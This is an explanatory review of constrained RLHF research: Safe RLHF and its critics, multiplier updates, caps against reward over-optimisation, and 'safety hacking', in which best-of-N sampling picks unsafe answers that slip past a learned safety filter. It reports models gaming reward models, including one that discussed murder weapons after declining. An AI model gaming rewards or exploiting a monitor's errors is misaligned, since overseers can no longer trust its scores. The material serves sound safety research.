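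The harm limit didn't prevent reward hacking. Dai and colleagues warn that training for too long against the same reward and cost models easily produces it. They used human ratings on a small test set to compare models from different points in each run, and kept one that had trained enough without over-optimising. The first cost model also missed some failures. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed several weapons.

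### Safe RLHF against fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the single reward $R - \nu C$, with seven values of the weight $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety for helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

The result supports adjusting the weight during training, but the experiments included no fixed weight between 2 and 5, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The comparison also doesn't show whether Safe RLHF did better because it found a better final weight or because the weight changed during training. The KL penalty matters to this question, as explained below.

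### Certifiable Safe RLHF and its fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the method's cost model marks harmless responses as unsafe. They also argue that its changing multiplier makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the updates.

Their theoretical argument about the cost model concerns two safe responses, one slightly worse than the other. The ranking term pushes the worse one's score up, and its safety label pushes the score down. With $K$ responses there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but only $K$ labels, so they conclude that the rankings eventually outweigh the labels as $K$ grows. In their example, five responses are enough to push a safe response's score above zero.

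However, the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes both labels every time a pair appears, so the number of labels grows with the number of rankings. If the better response scores −0.9, the loss is lowest when the worse one scores −0.45, so the ranking term pulls the worse one's score only halfway towards zero, however many times the pair appears.

The empirical objection is harder to dismiss. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, Pandit and colleagues found that its cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. One flagged response refused to answer a question about obtaining secret government data and called the idea "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues suspect that the cost model reacts to alarming words. These results imply an accuracy of 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues report.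 A constant upward shift in the scores would also produce this pattern, and in that case moving the threshold would fix much of it.

Their replacement is a classifier that is trained only on safe and unsafe labels and gives scores between 0 and 1. Trained on the same data, it correctly classified 444 of the safe responses and 526 of the unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The version Pandit and colleagues used in training had the advantage of starting from a chat model that had already had safety training and learning from 2,500 selected examples, including harmless responses that contain alarming words.

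For the training objective, they fix $\lambda$ and maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

This penalises only the amount by which the average exceeds the limit, and gives no credit for being under it. It therefore differs from the fixed penalties that failed on the small problems, though it looks similar.

In the delivery car example, a fine of 50 for every collision made the car more cautious than the limit required. Suppose instead that the fine applies only to the amount by which average collisions exceed 0.1 a day. Extra reckless days then add pay without adding a fine until they make up 18% of all days. Beyond that, each one adds 20 in pay and 24.5 in fines. The best policy is therefore to drive recklessly on exactly 18% of days, and any fine above 40.8 gives the same result.

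This holds for CMDPs generally when the duality gap is zero. If $\lambda^*$ is the correct multiplier and $\pi^*$ is a best feasible policy, then every policy satisfies $J_r(\pi) \le J_r(\pi^*) + \lambda^*(J_c(\pi) - d)$. When $\lambda$ is larger than $\lambda^*$, every infeasible policy scores below $\pi^*$. The designer needs only a large enough $\lambda$, but choosing one still takes some knowledge of the task. For example, a penalty of 50 can become too small if the car's reward increases.

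Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee: the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. Their proof assumes that the best feasible policy's average reward is non-negative. This may not hold, since reward models often give negative scores, and without it the required $\lambda$ doubles. They trained with $\lambda = 20$, which guarantees an excess of at most 0.05 only if no reward is larger than 1 in absolute value. They acknowledge that in practice they choose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment and don't use $R_{\max}$.

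At $\lambda = 30$, every response in the experiments was safe, but many became much less helpful, even though in theory too large a penalty does no harm. Noise is one likely reason. The algorithm estimates the average cost from a small batch and applies the full penalty if the estimate is over the limit, and none otherwise. If the correct multiplier is 2 and the fixed one is 20, reward and penalty roughly balance when a tenth of the batches are over the limit. The true average then has to be about 1.3 standard deviations of batch noise below the limit, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes it lower. A primal-dual method avoids this bias because its multiplier also falls when the cost is under the limit.

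To separate the effects of their two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training. People judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% |
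| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Both changes helped, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, gave similar results. The new classifier therefore looks like a real improvement, at least for prompts of this kind.

The case for the fixed penalty is weaker, because the comparison doesn't show that both objectives enforced the same limit equally strictly. A Lagrangian method is designed to stop reducing harm at the limit, while a strong fixed penalty keeps reducing it past that point. The limit is also unclear. Pandit and colleagues list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which a score between 0 and 1 cannot meet. If those values are taken literally, the penalty always applied, and the method was an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight of 20. If they used the sign convention of Dai and colleagues, the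 limit was an average harm score of 0.4 or 0.5, which is far too loose to explain why over 90% of responses were safe.

### Does the KL penalty remove the ties?

In the small problems, policies tied at the correct multiplier because the penalised return was linear in the occupancy measure. The KL penalty adds curvature. If two different policies had the same highest score, a mixture of them would score higher than either, so only one policy can be best for each $\lambda$. It has an explicit formula, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive for constraints of this kind:

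$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the correct multiplier, this policy is the solution of the constrained problem. So among all possible policies, the KL penalty does remove the ties, and a fixed weight is enough if it is exactly right.

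How exact it has to be depends on $\beta$. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with the same reward and limit as the two-action problem that Lu and colleagues solved with an entropy bonus. The first of two responses earns the reward, and the model may give it at most 30% of the time. The reference model gives it exactly 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.05. With the KL penalty, the best policies are as follows.

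| $\lambda$ | Share of the first response |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 54% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.05 | 14% |

An error of 5% in the multiplier nearly doubles or halves the share. Huang and colleagues show that a small change in $\lambda$ changes the average cost by an amount proportional to $1/\beta$, so a weaker KL penalty requires a more accurate multiplier. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the shares in the table approach the old all-or-nothing choice. With a stronger penalty, the multiplier can be less accurate, but the model stays closer to its original behaviour. The formula also shows that the best policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference model could give, including harmful ones.

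Huang and colleagues use the formula to avoid primal-dual training. They sample responses from the reference model, score them, and compute the correct multiplier from those scores alone. They then train the language model once, with that multiplier as a fixed weight. This saves a lot of computation, but the calculation assumes that training can reach the best of all possible policies. A neural network may not be able to represent that policy, and training may not find it. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) criticizes one-shot methods for this and goes back to alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier.

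If the KL penalty makes one fixed weight sufficient, a model trained with the right $\nu$ should have matched Safe RLHF. None of the models trained with fixed weights did, which suggests that the right weight lay between the values tested, or that a multiplier that changes during training helps a network reach a good policy. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Optimistic updates

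Even when each $\lambda$ has a unique best policy, training may not converge to the right one, because the policy and the multiplier can keep oscillating as each adjusts to the other. Li and colleagues address this with an optimistic primal-dual method, which makes a trial update of both, uses it to predict how they will change, and then makes the actual update from that prediction.

They prove that, with exact updates over all possible policies, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. This last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy. The proof assumes that some policy is strictly within every limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. For neural networks, they prove only that the final policy reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. Its size depends on the errors in each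 update and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for a language model because there are so many possible responses.

In the two-response example, their method converges and the standard one spirals away, but this result depends on the step size, which was 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that the standard method also converges if both steps are smaller than $\beta/0.21$, or about 0.24. The KL penalty damps the oscillations, and without it no step size would be small enough. Updating the policy first, and then the multiplier from the new policy, also appears to converge at 0.6.

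The language-model experiment has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They chose step sizes to destabilise the standard method, using about five times Dai and colleagues' step size for the policy and 12 to 50 times theirs for the multiplier. With these steps, the optimistic method met the limit with competitive rewards, and the standard method ended up less safe. This is evidence that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but not that Safe RLHF fails to converge at its usual settings. The scores also came from the same reward and cost models used in training.

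Their practical version is also simpler than the theory. The policy step is ordinary PPO, and the only change is that the multiplier update uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of $g_t$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient for the multiplier. The new expression is $g_t$ plus its latest change, and over many updates these changes sum to the current gradient. The method therefore amounts to the standard update plus a term proportional to the current gradient. Stooke and colleagues had used the same kind of term to damp oscillations in Safety Gym.

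### Models that see images, and a limit on refusals

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text. They collected separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, and graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. They report that training with the constraint improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains the same kind of model under two limits, one on substantive help with harmful requests and one on refusals, each with its own multiplier. The second limit guards against a useless model that refuses everything, which Safe RLHF relies on the reward to prevent. The costs are probabilities between 0 and 1, which limits how much a very safe response can offset a harmful one. If the average probability of harmful help is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can have a probability of 0.5 or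 more.

The scorer rates only the response, and the training data label each prompt as harmful or benign. The scorer doesn't classify prompts itself because models that do so tend to flag innocent ones, and a reward based on those classifications would push the language model towards refusing everything.

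## Capping the reward models: constraints against over-optimisation

Safe RLHF limits harm, but it doesn't limit how far training can raise the reward model's score for helpfulness. To avoid over-optimising the reward model, Safe RLHF's developers manually picked a version that had not trained for too long, using human ratings. During over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses first improve and then get worse. Typical symptoms are padding and invented facts that make an answer sound expert.

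In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that they found the effect regardless of the size of the smaller reward model used in training or how much data it was trained on. One possible remedy is to constrain the reward itself, so that training stops raising a score once it is no longer a good guide to quality.

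### Two rewards for a chatbot

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, to read up to five utterances and write the next one. Two automatic rewards compared its reply with the real one:

- **METEOR** scores how closely the wording matches, counting synonyms as well as identical words.
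- **Intent** is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

Human ratings were too expensive, so the evaluation score was an average of six other automatic metrics, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Three measure overlap with the real reply, and three are meant to measure the diversity of the model's text.

The researchers first trained on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds for each. In both cases, the evaluation score rose as the reward increased, then fell once the reward passed a certain value, which they call the proxy point.

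### Why correlated rewards shift the proxy point

With two rewards, the proxy points found by training on each one separately can both be wrong. Suppose, for example, that the scores $A$ and $B$ both start at 0, and quality is $-(A-4)^2 - (B-4)^2$, which is highest when both scores are 4. If training on $A$ leaves $B$ at 0, quality peaks at $A = 4$, the correct value. If the rewards are correlated, so that every 2-point rise in $A$ also raises $B$ by 1, quality peaks at $A = 4.8$, because between 4 and 4.8 the improvement in $B$ outweighs the overshoot in $A$. If training on $B$ raises $A$ in the same way, its proxy point is also 4.8, and a designer who used 4.8 for both thresholds would overshoot on both.

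Moskovitz and colleagues therefore looked for a joint proxy point. They pooled the measurements from all ten runs, fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards, and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. This gave thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The peak is a prediction, since none of the runs had reached that combination, but the joint thresholds later gave better results than the separate ones.

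### At most, at least or exactly

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected score from reward $i$, and $\theta_i$ its threshold. The researchers compared three ways of using the thresholds with ordinary PPO. Their published version gives these objectives:

| | Maximises | Constraint on each reward | Once a reward passes its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | None | Training keeps raising it |
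| All-PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | $J_i \le \theta_i$ | A penalty pushes it back down |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | $J_i \ge \theta_i$ | Training stops rewarding it |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | $J_i = \theta_i$ | A penalty pushes it back down |

All-PPO is the most direct way to cap a reward, but every policy that reaches both caps within the KL limit has the same weighted sum. The objective therefore doesn't distinguish a policy that has barely changed from one that has drifted much further. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO avoid this by treating the rewards as constraints and making the main objective to minimise KL divergence from the original model. The idea comes from Gao and his co-authors, who compared KL divergence to a resource that a policy uses to gain reward. Without the reward thresholds, the best policy would be the original model.

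In theory, the best policy for ξ-PPO has the form that Huang and colleagues derived for training with a KL penalty, so the constraints only determine the weights on the rewards. They set the weights so that the scores equal the thresholds, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weights.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO also differ less than they appear to. The pressure to stay close to the original model normally pulls both scores back towards that model's, so a policy that must score at least 0.48 gains nothing by scoring higher. The two methods differ when raising one reward also pushes the other above its threshold. μ-PPO can then only reduce the second reward's weight to zero, whereas ξ-PPO can make it negative.

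During training, each reward has a weight $w_i$, and closeness has the weight $2 - w_1 - w_2$. A squashing function keeps each $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in μ-PPO and between −1 and 1 in ξ-PPO. When both scores are far below their thresholds, nearly all the weight goes to the rewards. Momentum in the multiplier updates could keep a weight high long after its constraint was satisfied, so the researchers used very little momentum.

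### Results on DailyDialog

Each run lasted 128,000 steps, with five seeds per method. For a fair comparison, the researchers chose PPO's fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

The constraints worked roughly as intended. ξ-PPO's scores settled close to both thresholds, and All-PPO's stayed below them. μ-PPO's scores reached both thresholds, but its intent score kept rising past the threshold. ξ-PPO finished with the highest evaluation score, with μ-PPO close behind. All-PPO scored lower, and in one run that Moskovitz and colleagues show, its multipliers and scores swung widely throughout training.

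The improvement over PPO was modest. Final scores for PPO and ξ-PPO, read from the paper's plots, lie between about 0.64 and 0.72, so the gap is at most about 0.08. PPO's trial runs varied only the weights and kept the KL target at 0.5, so a better target might have narrowed the gap.

Two further tests support the use of proxy points. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable than PPO's. In the second test, lowering both thresholds by 10% (to about 0.21 and 0.43) made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower. When the thresholds were raised by 10% (to about 0.25 and 0.53), training put too little weight on closeness and over-optimised the rewards. The method therefore needs fairly accurate thresholds.

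The researchers suggest that the constrained methods did well because the weights changed during training, and cite Szepesvári's point that even the correct multipliers can fail if they are fixed. That failure came from ties between policies, which the KL objective removes in theory, so the argument has less force here. Changing weights may still help a neural network train, but the experiment didn't test this with a run that held ξ-PPO's final weights fixed.

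### Finding the thresholds in a single run

Ten preliminary runs are expensive, so the researchers also tried to find the thresholds during training. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum without needing gradients. With two thresholds, it works with a triangle of three candidate pairs:

1. Train with ξ-PPO until the policy reaches each pair, and record its evaluation score there.
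2. Reflect the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two, and continue training towards the new pair.
3. If the new pair is very good, try going further in that direction. If it is bad, try a pair closer to the midpoint or shrink the whole triangle towards the best pair.
4. Repeat from step 2.

For example, if the intent and METEOR pairs are (0.40, 0.16), (0.44, 0.16) and (0.42, 0.20), and the first is the worst, the midpoint of the other two is (0.43, 0.18), so the next pair to try is (0.46, 0.20).

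The search has to start near the original model's scores. Otherwise, it tries pairs of scores that no policy can reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers also limited the time spent on any one pair to an eighth of the run. The whole search took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and the resulting policy performed strongly.

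In one run the search stopped at a local maximum, though other runs found the global one. Moskovitz and colleagues also caution that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair. They didn't test the search with more than two rewards, where it would be harder.

### What the thresholds depend on

Finding a proxy point requires measuring the true objective, or something close to it. This is less demanding than in Osei's cleaning gridworld, where the cost function had to account for every unit of dirt. Here the designer needs only an occasional score for the whole policy, which human raters could provide by judging a sample of replies. But anyone who can get those scores can also stop training when the scores begin to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that early stopping works badly with several rewards, because each passes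 its proxy point at a different time. That is plausible, but they don't report a comparison with early stopping.

The evaluation score is a bigger weakness. The researchers state that they picked its six metrics so that over-optimisation would occur with both rewards, not to model human preferences. The rise and fall therefore partly results from how they built the test. Three of the metrics reward overlap with the real reply, much as METEOR does, and one of the "diversity" metrics is the length of the longest reply.

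The sample replies show that the evaluation score is still far from human judgement, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. In one conversation, a speaker says they really wanted to get into New York University but were not accepted. The person in the transcript says they are sorry to hear it, while the ξ-PPO model generates "What did you do?" A few samples like this can't show which method is better, though.

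### The same method with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained Alpaca-7B against a single learned reward model and measured quality with a larger gold model. The gold model was trained on 57,000 preference pairs and labelled the 30,000 pairs used to train the smaller reward models. To set the threshold, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall, and kept the most cautious value.

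The constraint kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward went on changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when over-optimisation begins. Policies with the same average score can differ widely in quality. A threshold measured along one training path may also be wrong for another, for the same reason that separate proxy points were wrong for correlated rewards.

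The result also suggests that training never converged. In theory, only one policy reaches a given score while staying as close as possible to the original model, so a run that had converged on it would have a steady gold reward. The researchers report instability, and response length varied unpredictably. They had replaced the original squashing function with a cut-off at −1 and 1, because their runs had too few updates for the multiplier to respond in time. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about using ξ-PPO with learned rewards, but a better-tuned version might do better.

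Their own explanation for over-optimisation is that the policy drifts towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token that would be extremely unlikely in the reward model's training data. In three PPO runs, they compared each new response with one from the original model and checked whether the reward model preferred the same one as the gold model:

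| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported responses | 75.9% | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Unsupported responses | 58.1% | 62.3% | 59.0% |

The reward model did little better than chance (50%) on unsupported responses, which became more common as training went on.

Their alternative gives unsupported tokens a very low value and leaves the other values unchanged. This restricts which responses the policy gives, whereas a proxy point restricts only their average score. With this method, proxy and gold rewards rose together for all three sizes of reward model. In a separate test, which used GPT-4o as the judge and didn't include ξ-PPO, the method beat the original Alpaca-7B in 57.5% of comparisons after 79 training steps and 61.5% after 158. PPO's win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8% over the same period.

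### Capping only the hacking part

A cap on the whole reward also blocks genuine improvements that would raise the score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to separate the part of the reward that reflects quality from the part that reflects hacking, and put a ceiling on the second part only. They start with a model that has already been through RLHF and proceed in three stages:

1. **Reconstruct the reward.** A network sees one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to pick out the trained model's. Its score estimates the reward that would explain the change in behaviour.
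2. **Split it into features.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into simpler components, expresses this score as a sum of contributions from separate features.
3. **Flag the hacking features.** Given a set of known hacked responses, the method flags each feature whose contribution to their reward is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

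In a test on excessive length, this flagged 22 features, including ones for needless caveats and for repeating a point in other words. The flagged features make up $\hat R_{\text{hack}}$ and the rest make up $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$. The constrained variant then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat R_{\text{clean}}\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat R_{\text{hack}}\bigr] \le \epsilon,$$

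with a KL penalty to keep the policy near the model being repaired. The ceiling $\epsilon$ is usually 10–20% of the original hacking part, and the multiplier follows the standard price step. This is an ordinary CMDP with the hacking part as its cost. It resembles Osei's split of the sensor reading into true reward and cost, except that here the split is learned and inexact.

Beigi and colleagues compared the ceiling with dropping the hacking part from the reward and with subtracting it at a fixed weight. They also tested several existing methods, including a stronger KL penalty. They measured rewards on a test with a known true reward, and refusal rates on a separate test for excessive caution.

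| | PPO | KL penalty | Hacking part dropped | Fixed penalty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.52 | 3.78 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Proxy reward minus true reward | 1.86 | 1.42 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The proxy reward is the sum of the first two rows. PPO scores 5.38 on it and the ceiling method 4.80, yet the ceiling method has the higher true reward. A constraint that removes reward hacking should produce this pattern.

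Most of the benefit, though, comes from identifying the hacking features. Dropping them achieves about five sixths of the ceiling's improvement in true reward over PPO, and a fixed penalty does as well as the ceiling. The advantage Beigi and colleagues claim for the ceiling is that it avoids tuning the penalty, but it still requires choosing $\epsilon$.

Setting the ceiling as a percentage of the hacking part makes sense only if the constant is left out. Their method can recover the reward only up to an additive constant, and their formula puts that constant in the hacking part. Suppose the flagged features contribute 1 on average. If the constant is 0, a 20% ceiling is 0.2, so the features' contribution must fall by 80%. If the constant is 4, the hacking part is 5 and the ceiling is 1. No policy can meet that ceiling, because the flagged features never contribute less than 0 and the hacking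 part therefore can't fall below 4.

The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked responses, so somebody must already know what the hacking looks like. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated exploits. If the policy finds a new exploit that raises the reward through unflagged features, the method treats the gain as clean reward and reinforces it.

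## Best-of-N sampling with a safety filter: when the constraint is itself a proxy

Like the ceiling on hacking features, any learned constraint can miss an exploit. The model that enforces it makes mistakes, and optimisation favours whatever gets past it with a high reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this weakness in a procedure simple enough to analyse exactly:

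1. A language model writes $N$ answers to the same prompt.
2. A learned safety model scores each answer and rejects those below a threshold.
3. A reward model scores the remaining answers, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. If the filter has rejected every answer, it returns nothing.

Best-of-N sampling selects among a language model's answers without changing its weights. The lesson may still carry over to CMDPs with learned costs, because training also maximizes reward over whatever a learned model permits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* connects the two explicitly by deriving a score for ranking sampled answers, $r - \lambda c$, from Safe RLHF's training objective.

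However, the filter checks each answer separately, whereas the usual CMDP limits an average. Training also changes which answers the model writes next, whereas best-of-$N$ draws independent samples from a fixed model. Wachi and colleagues suggest that procedures that keep steering towards high scores may exploit the filter's errors more, but their results don't cover such procedures.

Safety hacking means returning an answer that passes the learned safety model but violates the true safety criterion. The limit itself is wrong in this case, whereas the delivery car that skipped the handover kept within a limit that measured collisions correctly.

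### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking has two stages. In the first, contamination, the filter accepts unsafe answers. In the second, amplification, the reward model ranks those answers above the safe ones, so the procedure returns them more often than a random choice among the accepted answers would.

To see how strong amplification can be, choose any reward score $t$. Let $s$ be the probability that a single sampled answer is accepted, safe and scores above $t$. Let $u$ be the probability that it is accepted, unsafe and scores above $t$. The procedure certainly returns an unsafe answer if the $N$ samples include none of the first kind and at least one of the second. The chance of getting none of the first kind is $(1-s)^N$, and the chance of getting neither kind is $(1-s-u)^N$. Subtracting gives a lower bound:

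$$\mathbb{P}(\text{safety hacking}) \;\ge\; (1-s)^N - (1-s-u)^N.$$

Suppose that 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer that passes. Setting $t$ to the highest score among those safe answers gives $s = 0$ and $u = 0.01$, so the bound becomes $1 - 0.99^N$. With the same filter, the bound rises from 0.01 for $N = 1$ to about 0.63 for $N = 100$ and about 0.99 for $N = 500$.

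The probability of safety hacking can approach 1 even if unsafe answers don't outscore every safe one. The bound holds for any $t$, so $t$ can rise with $N$. The probability approaches 1 if the expected number of safe samples above $t$ shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This happens, for example, when the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a wider spread on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

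Wachi and colleagues simulated such a case. Each sample had a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being unsafe and accepted, and a 60% chance of being correctly rejected. Safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on unsafe ones. As $N$ rose from 1 to 8,192, the safety hacking rate rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. When the researchers set both standard deviations to 0.2, the rate fell to zero by $N = 32$. Whether more samples made the procedure safer or more dangerous therefore depended on which group's rewards had the more extreme overestimates.

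### Why small average errors don't prevent it

Average error is a poor guide to best-of-N sampling because it describes typical answers, and the procedure returns an extreme one. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a language model that has only two possible answers. One is safe, and the safety filter and the reward model both score it correctly. The other is unsafe and appears with probability $\varepsilon$. The filter scores the unsafe answer exactly at the acceptance threshold and the reward model slightly overrates it, so the procedure returns it whenever it appears.

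If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the threshold is 0.95 and the overrating is 0.1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.03 for the filter and 0.003 for the reward model. Both models would look very accurate in a test, yet the probability of returning the unsafe answer is $1 - 0.999^N$, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 samples. If $\varepsilon$ is ten times smaller, both errors shrink by a factor of about three, but ten times as many samples bring the probability back to 95%.

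A good filter still helps when $N$ is modest. The procedure can return an unsafe answer only if at least one sample is both unsafe and accepted, which happens with probability at most $N\varepsilon$. With ten samples and the same $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, that probability is at most 1%. The danger comes from increasing $N$ without improving the filter.

### Staying close to the filtered reference distribution

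If the extreme search causes the amplification, limiting how selective the procedure can be should help. Let $\pi_{\text{acc}}$ be the language model's own distribution of answers, restricted to those the filter accepts, and let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe answers in it. For any other way $\pi$ of choosing among accepted answers, define

$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{acc}}(y)}.$$

$C$ is 1 when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{acc}}$, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on answers that were rare. Wachi and colleagues prove that

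$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\,\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

Their term for keeping $C$ small is coverage control. It works because a policy can return a rare group of answers often only by greatly raising that group's probability, which makes $C$ large. If 1% of accepted answers are unsafe, a policy that returns only unsafe answers must have a $C$ of at least 100. At $C = 2$, the unsafe share can be at most about 11%, and at $C = 1.1$ about 4%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of samples, so drawing more of them can't weaken it.

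Coverage control doesn't remove contamination. At $C = 1$ the procedure picks accepted answers exactly as the language model would, and 1% of them are still unsafe. Reducing $\kappa$ requires a better filter, and here average accuracy does matter. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, a threshold of 0.95 and 80% of answers accepted, a second bound in the paper limits $\kappa$ to about 0.35%.

To control coverage, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which clips the reward scores to a fixed range and draws an accepted answer at random, giving more weight to higher scores. A parameter $\beta$ penalises concentration and guarantees that $C$ is at most 1 plus the range divided by $\beta$. In the simulation, $\beta = 1$ kept the safety hacking rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every $N$, while weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.02$ let the rate rise to 15% at the largest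 $N$. The guarantee for $\beta = 1$ was much looser than the simulated result. With a range of 4, it allows a $C$ of up to 5, and with 2.5% of accepted answers unsafe, the bound on the rate is about 34%.

### Experiments with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts from three collections designed to provoke harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, wrote 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, accepted answers with a safety score of at least 0.95. Beaver, the reward model released with Safe RLHF, ranked them. Because nobody can observe true safety directly, a separate model, the HarmBench classifier, judged whether the returned answer was unsafe.

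They also repeated the test with a different reward model, Skywork, and separately with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma. An unsafe answer can win either because none of the accepted answers is safe or because it outscores every safe answer that was accepted. The table gives each as a percentage of the cases in which the procedure returned an answer.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, $N=1$ | Unsafe, $N=256$ | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
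|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

The last two columns are for $N = 256$. With one sample there is nothing to rank, so the whole rate comes from contamination. With 256 samples, a safe answer is nearly always available, and the outcome usually depends on the reward model. Beaver's own scores rose with $N$, but the returned answers got lower scores from GPT-5 mini, which judged both helpfulness and safety.

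The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because changing only the ranking reversed the trend, while the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety judgements stayed the same. This may be because Beaver was trained on rankings of helpfulness alone, with harm left to a separate cost model, so a detailed answer to a dangerous request can score well. If so, separating reward from cost means that the reward model offers no protection when the cost model makes a mistake. Two reward models are too few to test this explanation.

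The effect is modest, and far from the near-certainty of the theory. With ShieldGemma, the rate rose by only 2.7 points, and the two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. Some of the measured safety hacking may also be disagreement between two imperfect classifiers. Coverage control is not always safer, either. With Skywork at $N = 256$, constrained pessimistic sampling had a rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score, because Skywork's top-ranked answers were safer than average.

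### Estimated costs in a CMDP

A similar problem arises when a CMDP uses an estimated cost $\hat c$ in place of the true cost $c$. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\hat c}(\pi) \le d,$$

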